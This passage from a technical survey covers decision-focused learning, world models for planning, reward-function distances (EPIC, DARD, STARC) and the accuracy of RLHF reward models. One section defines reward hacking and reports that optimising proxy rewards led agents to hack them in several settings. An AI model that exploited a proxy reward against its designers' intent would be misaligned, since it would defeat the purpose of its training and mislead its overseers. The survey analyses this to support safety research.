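| Shortest path, degree 4 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 28.5 | 178.2 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 33.8 |
| Scheduling, second instance | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Matching, second instance | 89.4 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

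When the linear model had the right form, squared error did as well as any other method. At degree 8, the listwise and pairwise losses had less than half the regret of squared error. Value-aware training showed the same pattern with small networks, where its advantage came from their limited capacity. On the matching problem, every method lost more than 80% of the achievable value, so the differences between methods hardly matter there.

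SPO+ did worse than squared error at degree 8, although *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that it generally performs very well in comparisons. The consistency theorem does not rule out the worse result, because it assumes the prediction function can be chosen freely, and a linear model restricts that choice.

In the second scheduling problem, using the pool and calling the solver for only 10% of the examples cut the listwise loss's training time from 120 to 40 seconds per pass through the data, while regret stayed at about 2%. However, ranking losses can produce predicted costs that are far from the real ones. Mandi and colleagues reduced this error by mixing the listwise loss with squared error, but regret then rose.

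### Differentiating through a planner

In a sequential problem, the model predicts the rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, and the solver is a planner. Regret has the same defect as before, because a small change in the model usually leaves the best policy, and therefore the regret, unchanged. Earlier methods got around this by smoothing the planning problem and differentiating the equations that define its solution. This requires solving a linear system with one row for every combination of state and action.

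Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, reduce the cost by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action:

$$y(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The expected return is then $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,y(s,a)$, and planning becomes a linear program. It maximises this sum over all non-negative $y$ that satisfy

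$$\sum_a y(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,y(s',a')$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The constraint says that visits to a state must come from starting there or arriving from somewhere else. The solver's solution uses one action in each state, so the derivative requires a system with only one row per state. In their inventory problem, with 36 states and 31 actions, that means 36 rows instead of 1,116.

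The occupancy measure changes smoothly with the predicted transitions even while the policy stays the same, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the gradient can point in the wrong direction. A model that wrongly predicts long stays in a profitable state scores highly even though its policy earns no more in reality. Zhao and colleagues therefore penalise predicted visits that are impossible under the true transitions, and prove that the true model then minimises the loss. The penalty also applies to a model that picks the best policy but predicts the wrong visits. This makes the loss stricter than regret, but gives it a usable gradient.

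To make training practical, the researchers also average the solutions of several randomly simplified linear programs, which smooths out sudden changes of policy, and learn to merge similar states. On cartpole, the full method had an average regret of about 3, compared with 10 for the older differentiable planner and 45 for a model trained on prediction error. It also trained 7.5 times faster than the older planner. On the inventory problem, it did only modestly better than training on prediction error. For the problems with finitely many states, training uses the true rewards and transition probabilities of every training problem, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not have.

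### D-JEPA: learning which plan succeeds

Models that work from images usually have too many possible states for this method. Planners that use LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead score plans by the distance between compressed images. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these distances become much less reliable among the candidates the model ranks highest. On a block-pushing task, the Spearman correlation between LeWorldModel's predicted and realised distances was 0.90 over all candidates but 0.11 among the four it ranked highest. When those four included both successes and failures, the model put 49% of the success–failure pairs in the wrong order, about as many as random guessing would.

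Correlation is bound to fall somewhat when the options are so similar. But on eight of 96 starts, the model ranked a failing plan first although a successful one was available.

Their method, D-JEPA, learns from the outcomes of the alternatives. The researchers restore the simulator to the same state, run every candidate plan, typically 63 of them, and record which ones succeed. A small network then looks at all the candidates together. For each one, it receives the difference between the predicted final state and the goal according to two pretrained models, along with the candidate's rank under each. It adds a correction $\delta_i$ to a base score $b_i$, a weighted average of the two ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1. The main part of the loss is

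$$-\log \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{successes}} p_i, \qquad p_i \propto e^{-(b_i + \delta_i)/T}$$

where lower scores are better and the temperature $T$ is small. This pushes probability towards plans that succeed, without requiring a complete ranking. A second term penalises failures placed ahead of successes near the top of the list. No correction can exceed 0.2 in either direction, so the network can swap two plans only if their base scores differ by less than 0.4.

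| | Comparison method | Its success rate | D-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, 256 starts | LeWorldModel | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| Block pushing, 256 starts | Four models' ranks combined | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Arm reaching, 128 starts | LeWorldModel | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| Simulated two-armed robots, 512 starts | Original robot policy | 61.7% | 76.8% |
| Real robot arm, 100 trials | Original planner | 64% | 81% |

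The real-robot result is encouraging, with 22 trials gained and five lost. In block pushing, the gain over simply combining four models is only five starts out of 256, even though Liu and colleagues chose starts where a better ranking could help most, because the candidates had mixed outcomes and close scores.

In a separate test on 128 block-pushing starts, the two-model version of D-JEPA succeeded 93.8% of the time, but JEPA-WM, an existing model, reached 98.4% with its ordinary distance. Combining four models' ranks gave 99.2%, and adding the learned correction did not change that result. Some of D-JEPA's advantage may therefore come from combining several models.

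A fixed pool of candidates may also exaggerate how much a better ranking helps. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the final candidates from a planner that searches for its own plans. On a maze task with a small search, the top-scored plan succeeded in 56% of episodes and a random final candidate in 34%, though 90% of episodes had at least one successful candidate. With a larger search, the top-scored and random candidates both succeeded in about 76% of episodes. Picking a successful candidate whenever one existed would have raised this to 92%, but replanning during the episode already achieved 91%.

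### World models that tell web actions apart

An agent that browses the web can propose several actions, predict the page each would lead to, and use a ranker to choose among them. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to reproduce the next page is trained mostly on text that no action changes. Its alternative is predicted-state matching, in which the world model reads the current page and an action, then writes a free-form description of the result. A second language model, the judge, receives this description and two real pages, one produced by that action and one by a different action from the same starting page. The world model is rewarded only if the judge picks the right page. The judge is given neither the starting page nor the action, so the description has to include what distinguishes the two pages.

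This trains the model to distinguish outcomes, and the ranker determines which is better. The data came from 2,839 recorded browsing sessions. The researchers looked for pages that appeared in several sessions and were left by different actions, which gave 7,730 decision points without any new browsing.

With the new model, the judge picked the right page in 80.8% of unseen examples. With a model trained on the same data to write out the full structure of the next page, the judge was right 47.8% of the time, slightly below chance. The same language model scored 62.9% before any training on this data. Two judges not used in training gave the new model similar scores, 81.3% and 79.3%, so it had not merely learned to suit one judge.

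This test matches the training objective, so performance in choosing actions is stronger evidence. In a benchmark with one preferred action and four rejected ones, a trained ranker put the preferred action first 55.8% of the time without predictions, 67.6% with predictions from an existing world model, and 72.7% with predictions from the new one. In complete web tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate was 13.9% with a single proposed action, 21.8% when GPT-4o ranked five proposed actions, and 28.5% when it also saw their predicted outcomes. The web tasks were not run with an ordinary world model for comparison, so the results show that predictions help but not that the new training objective was responsible.

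### Two ranking losses that failed

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports a case where ranking losses did not help. A simulated robot has to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses distances with 32 laser beams but cannot directly observe how the obstacles move. Wang trained four models on the same data and used each with the same planner for 200 episodes:

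| | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics plus learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

The three single models earned statistically equivalent rewards, to within one unit, even though the largest prediction error among them was twice the smallest. The paper's abstract reports equivalence for all four models, but the ensemble did clearly worse despite having the second-lowest error.

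Wang then added a ranking loss to training. The first version took the "true" order of two plans from the model's own predictions, and the model learned to predict the same outcome for every action. The printed formula does not explain this collapse, because it penalizes identical predictions by the full margin. Whatever the cause, such a loss contains no information about the real order of the plans.

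The second version used the real cost of each plan. Prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the model's top choice still differed from the truly best action 94% of the time. That rate is a poor measure of regret because it counts a near tie as a full mistake, and if the test used the planner's usual 50 candidates, choosing at random would be wrong 98% of the time. But the ranking loss did not improve the rate.

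Wang argues that hidden variables cause the ranking errors, and that no loss can train a model to predict what it cannot observe. This is plausible when a hidden variable affects the plans differently. If an obstacle is equally likely to come from the left or the right, and nothing reveals which, any model will misrank the two detours half the time. However, Wang argues in another appendix of the same paper that hidden variables mostly add the same error to every plan. Such errors would cancel in the ranking, so they could not explain why the model's top choice was so often wrong.

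Better information about danger did help. Penalising plans that passed close to obstacles the robot could currently sense cut collisions from 26% to 1%. Penalising plans for which the model was uncertain raised collisions to 34%, because the model was often confident near obstacles. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observable tasks with abrupt penalties, such as those for collisions, and says prediction error and planning quality do correlate in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. The failure of two losses in one environment is also weak evidence against ranking losses in general.

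### Several outcomes from one state

Training on a ranking loss, like measuring regret, requires the true outcomes of at least two options from the same situation, while training on prediction error requires only one. In the route problem, one day's travel times are enough to calculate the total time for every possible route, whereas a robot's log records the outcome of only the action the robot took.

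Adding more data from the same policy may not teach a model to rank actions. Suppose an action adds to a robot's position, and the recorded policy always moves the robot halfway towards zero, so every record shows the position halving. A model in which the position halves by itself and actions do nothing fits the data perfectly, but it cannot rank any two actions. In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for locally linear responses. Their remedy, Fork-JEPA, uses a simulator to run the recorded action and an alternative from the same recorded state, and trains the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. It also keeps an ordinary prediction loss, because an error shared by both predicted states can still change which one appears closer to a goal.

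They tested it in an environment where actions have different effects in four hidden zones. Their base model reached goals in another zone 35% of the time. Adding 60% more ordinary data raised this to 38%, while adding 1,024 pairs of alternative actions, about 0.5% more data, raised it to 48%. Most of the benefit might come from the data rather than the loss. When the model instead learned to predict each outcome in a pair separately, it reached 42%, and after the researchers added another loss that helps the model retain information about the previous state, the two versions scored 68% and 67%. In the web experiment, by contrast, changing the loss while keeping the same data made a large difference, perhaps because whole pages contain so much irrelevant detail.

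*CarlHOI* (2026) collects similar data for a simulated humanoid, running five or nine commands from each saved state. It subtracts the average from both the predicted scores and the real returns before comparing them, so an error shared by all the commands does not count. *AD-WM* (2026) trains its predictions to retain information about the action taken, without running alternatives. This may keep different actions distinguishable, but the outcomes of the alternatives remain unknown.

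A real robot can return to an earlier state only approximately. In Wu and colleagues' tests, starting the two actions from noticeably different states made predictions of the actions' effects much less accurate but lowered success by at most 7 percentage points. This problem hardly arises with language models, because anyone can reuse the exact prompt and compare several answers to it. Most reward models get their training pairs this way.

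## When two reward functions order all policies the same way

A comparison between two answers shows which one is better, but not by how much. A reward model that learns from such comparisons can rank every outcome correctly and still rank policies incorrectly, just as model B ranked three states correctly but misranked the gamble and the sure route that led to them.

### Ordering outcomes and ordering policies

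Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but an agent optimises a proxy reward that gives them 0, 1 and 1.1. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly. One policy always reaches the middle outcome, and another reaches the worst and the best with equal probability. Their expected true rewards are 1 and 5, but their expected proxy rewards are 1 and 0.55, so the agent chooses the first policy and gets 4 less true reward on average. If the second policy's chance of reaching the best outcome is anywhere between 10% and 91%, the two rewards rank the policies differently.

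Decision theory gives an exact condition for avoiding this. Two utility functions give the same ranking of all gambles over a set of outcomes exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, $U_2 = aU_1 + b$ with $a > 0$. The values of any two outcomes that differ in utility determine $a$ and $b$, and therefore every other value. In the example, 0 and 1 keep their values, so the best outcome would have to keep its value of 10. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares this to reinforcement learning, where a policy is a gamble over whole trajectories. The parallel is imperfect because some gambles over trajectories do not correspond to any policy.

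### Three changes that preserve the order of all policies

If there are finitely many states and actions, and the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the next state, then two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) state this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The original proof is in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

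Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the earlier model that doubled everything.

Potential shaping gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. It turns a reward $R_1$ into a new reward $R_2$ by adding this amount whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a checkpoint has a potential of 10, while every other state has 0. The agent gains 9 on entering the checkpoint and loses 10 on leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the loss to 9, so the visit adds nothing to its total reward. If it stays forever, it loses 1 at every step, and those losses, once discounted, also add up to 9. The total change in reward therefore depends only on the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A bonus for entering with no penalty for leaving would change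 the order, because the agent could collect it repeatedly by going in and out.

Redistribution over next states changes the reward for particular results of an action but keeps the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[R_2(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[R_1(s,a,s')]$$

If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure is equivalent to a reward of 5 for either. Impossible transitions can have any reward. Unlike the other two changes, this kind of change depends on how likely each outcome is in the environment. If the action starts to succeed 90% of the time, its average reward becomes 9 under the first scheme but stays at 5 under the second.

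No other change preserves the order because a policy's return is a linear function of its occupancy measure, the discounted count of visits described earlier. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region, and two linear functions rank all points in such a region the same way only if they increase in the same direction. With 10 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 numbers, but removing shaping and redistribution leaves only 30 dimensions that affect the order of policies.

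### Why squared distance is a poor measure

The squared distance between two reward functions counts these harmless changes as errors, as it did with the doubled model. It can also be very small when two reward functions order all policies in opposite ways, as with a reward of 0.001 for success and a reward of −0.001.

Researchers often avoid the problem by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring the policy's true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the learned reward. A good result can also be misleading. Suppose the true order of three states, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and the learned order is A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of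 the three.

### EPIC: removing shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues instead compare the rewards directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes potential shaping by subtracting average rewards:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. In the checkpoint example, if half of the drawn states are the checkpoint, the bonus of 9 for entering it becomes $9 - 4.95 - 4.5 + 0.45 = 0$.

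The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The correlation does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In one small gridworld, a reward given only at the goal and a rescaled, shaped version of it look different, but their EPIC distance is 0. Two other rewards differ in how heavily they penalise a fall off a cliff. They have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves as intended, but not if it sometimes slips. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, even though testing the trained policies without slipping would have shown no difference.

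EPIC also limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the regret of using $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

$K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. $K$ is never below 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward. The bound is useful only when the distance is very small.

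The experiments give better evidence that EPIC is useful. Gleave and colleagues trained rewards for a maze in several ways, measured their distance from the true reward on three kinds of data, and then trained policies on them. They repeated the policy training in a second maze with the wall moved:

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return | True return, wall moved |
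|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

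The rewards with small distances led to good policies in both mazes, and those with large distances led to bad ones, except for Mirage, which Gleave and colleagues designed to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where its reward is higher than at the goal. The expert never goes near that state, so on expert data Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward.

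### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws the state and next state independently, it may ask for the reward of a household robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward function can answer sensibly, but a learned one has never seen such a case, so its answer is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

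$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

with $S'$ following from $s$, and $S''$ from $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, but they are usually close.

On a task with a simulated robot arm, a reward fitted to labels gave a return of 82 and one fitted to comparisons gave 33. With data from random actions, EPIC placed the reward fitted to comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the one fitted to labels (0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels, but this small difference gives little indication of the large drop in return. Using a learned model of the environment gave almost the same distances on these data. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring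 transitions all have similar rewards, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to remove all three harmless differences. It is a family of distances, each built in three steps.

The first step removes shaping and redistribution together. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, compute its value function under $R$, and replace the reward with

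$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The second step divides the result by its own size, which removes scaling. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version in which the first step picks the smallest equivalent reward and the third takes half the straight-line distance, so the result is between 0 and 1.

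For a one-off choice, the first step just subtracts the average reward. In the opening example, this gives $(-3.67, -2.67, 6.33)$ for the true reward and $(-0.7, 0.3, 0.4)$ for the proxy. After each is scaled to length 1, half the distance between them is 0.42.

A STARC distance $d$ limits regret from above and below. Suppose the agent moves from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good under the proxy $R_2$. Let $W$ be the largest true loss that any such move can cause, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. For every environment there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

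$$L\,d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; W \;\le\; U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The upper bound guarantees that the loss is small when the distance is small, and the lower bound guarantees that some pair of policies has a large loss when the distance is large. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors.

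Both the distance and the worst loss are easy to calculate for one-off choices among three actions, including the earlier models A and B:

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Distance | Worst loss $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 2 | 20, 18, 4 (doubled) | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2 | 9.4, 9.6, 2 (model A) | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 10, 9, 2 | 15, 12, 4 (model B) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
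| 10, 9, 2 | −10, −9, −2 | 1 | 1 |

Model B ranks the three actions correctly and model A does not, yet model A is slightly closer to the truth because the distance also compares policies that choose at random. Under model B, taking action 1 eight times in 11 and action 3 otherwise is as good as always taking action 2, but this mix actually earns 1.18 less. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action doesn't need that comparison, so the distance is too strict a test of a model for such an agent.

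Skalse and colleagues use the same framework to criticise the earlier distances. EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on the worst loss relative to the range of possible returns. The EPIC distance can also be positive for two rewards that order policies the same way in every environment. DARD has no proven regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it. In one counterexample, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards differ only on transitions that never happen. All policies are equally good under each reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

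EPIC does have the advantage of not depending on how the environment behaves. A STARC distance applies to one environment, so a new environment requires a new calculation. Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that would still be informative when the environment changed.

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the same norms. A different choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. EPIC's correlation depended heavily on the norms, and one alternative choice cut it to 0.052.

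STARC was less precise on a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, whose actual distance is 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is as expected, but since the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, it can't be used to certify that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

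### Low error on the data and high regret

Mirage shows that a learned reward can fit its data almost perfectly and still lead to a bad policy. For a simpler example, suppose one action is truly worth 5 and another 0, and the second makes up one in 10,000 recorded actions. A reward model that scores the first correctly but gives the second a 10 has a mean squared error of only 0.01. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action will always take the second and get 0 instead of 5.

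*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret that combines the learned reward's error on the sampled data with a coverage factor, which measures how well the data cover a path of models between the one optimised for the learned reward and the one optimised for the true reward. Low error is therefore reassuring only if the data include what the agent will do after optimisation. The rewards inferred from demonstrations in the maze experiment had a similar weakness. The policies trained alongside them earned about −5, but new policies trained on the finished rewards earned about −30 because they reached different states.

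Some errors on the data are harmless, such as a different constant added to the rewards for each prompt. Every policy receives the same prompts, so these constants don't change the order of policies, however much they add to the squared error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting the rewards themselves with fitting the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. When the learner chooses from a finite set of reward functions, the paper's error bound for fitting rewards includes a term for these constants that more data cannot remove, while the bound for fitting differences has no such term. With linear reward functions, neither method is always better, because taking differences can make the estimates noisier.

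Multiplying the rewards for each prompt by a different positive factor also keeps the order of the answers to each prompt but can reverse the order of policies. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one policy beats another by 2 on the first prompt and loses by 1 on the second. Its average reward is higher by 0.5. If the rewards for the second prompt triple, its average reward becomes lower by 0.5.

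### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no policy is strictly better than another under the proxy and strictly worse under the true reward. They prove that when all policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either order them exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. A proxy that treats only some unequal policies as ties is therefore hackable.

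The proof is simplest if the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of an episode. If the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant across policies, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Suppose the agent follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. The value of this mixture rises steadily with $\lambda$ under both rewards. Any other policy has the same value as the mixture with some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the true reward and some $\lambda = \beta$ under the proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy and both rewards give the same order.

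The result still holds if we restrict the agent to policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or to policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets still contain a solid region of policies, which is all the proof for ordinary policies requires.

Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward for each room is 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never reverses a comparison. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in importance depends on how large they are. Giving 1 for every room works if the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, but fails if they are 1, 1.5 and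 3, because the third room is then worth more than the other two combined.

Even the safe proxies rank some policies wrongly if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend checking the resulting policy before deploying it. But they describe their definition as arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". Under this definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and the agent is very unlikely to find either policy. Optimisation does not always lead the agent to a harmful reversal. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan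 and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### When only the best policy matters

If the agent will always find an optimal policy, the proxy only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate show that this allows many more changes to the reward. One can pick any new value for each state, then choose rewards so that the truly optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it. The shortfalls can be any size, so the other actions can rank in any order.

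In the opening example, the proxy meets this condition if the agent can choose the best outcome, but not if its only choice is between the sure outcome and the even gamble. The condition also assumes perfect optimisation. An agent that stops optimising early may end up with any suboptimal policy, and a proxy that meets only this weaker condition may rank those policies in the wrong order.

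## Ranking accuracy of reward models for language models

Training a language model on a learned reward almost never reaches an optimal policy. Developers use the reward model to pick among a few answers, or they train against it only briefly. The reward model's usefulness therefore depends on how well it ranks the answers the language model produces during this selection or training.

### From comparisons to scores

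In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other language models compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

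Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. If the labeller preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, but doubling the scores changes it. If 73% of people prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores 1 point higher. The difference in scores therefore reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, not necessarily how much better it is. With only one label per pair, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between its scores.

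Developers can use the finished model for best-of-$n$, which keeps the top-scoring of $n$ answers and depends only on their order. They can also train the language model, which is now the policy, by policy gradient to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this training and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

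Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tied score as half correct. They also show that accuracy depends on the test data. Using the same training data and loss, they compared ordinary reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, with implicit ones, which compute the score from the probability the language model assigns to the answer. The implicit models were usually less accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but they did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code.

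### How well accuracy predicts results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ranked the good answer above each bad one 90% of the time, with each comparison independent of the others, would succeed on 73% of these prompts. The best model they list averaged 84.1% over the benchmark's six domains.

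In a test of whether these scores predict performance elsewhere, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including maths, coding and factual knowledge. The average quality of the picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. This is a strong result for best-of-$n$, but weaker evidence for choosing between two leading models, because the 113 models varied widely in quality.

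In training, however, reward model accuracy made little difference above a modest threshold. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with the 60.3 of a version trained directly on the preference data.

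Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse in PPO because they had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the Tulu model, and so did not share a lineage with the policy. Both models descend from the same base model, so the mismatch came only from later training. Changing the penalty $\lambda$ did not close the gap. Performance also dropped, though by less, when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, rather than use the finished reward model.

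*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two answers suits a particular user. Both answers are meant to be good, but one violates the user's stated criteria. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. The reward models were not given the user's history in the main test, so they could beat chance only because personal criteria partly overlap with general quality. Consistent with this overlap, human raters found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful on average.

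Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark strongly predicts results, but the Spearman correlations were only 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these figures come from six reward models, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the small number of models.

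### The right order with too little spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one way an accurate reward model can fail in training. A perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-$n$, but for policy gradient, the scores of the policy's likely answers must also be far enough apart. They measure this spread by the reward variance, $\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

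For example, suppose two reward models score the same three answers:

| | Policy's probability | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | about 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | about 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Terrible answer | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

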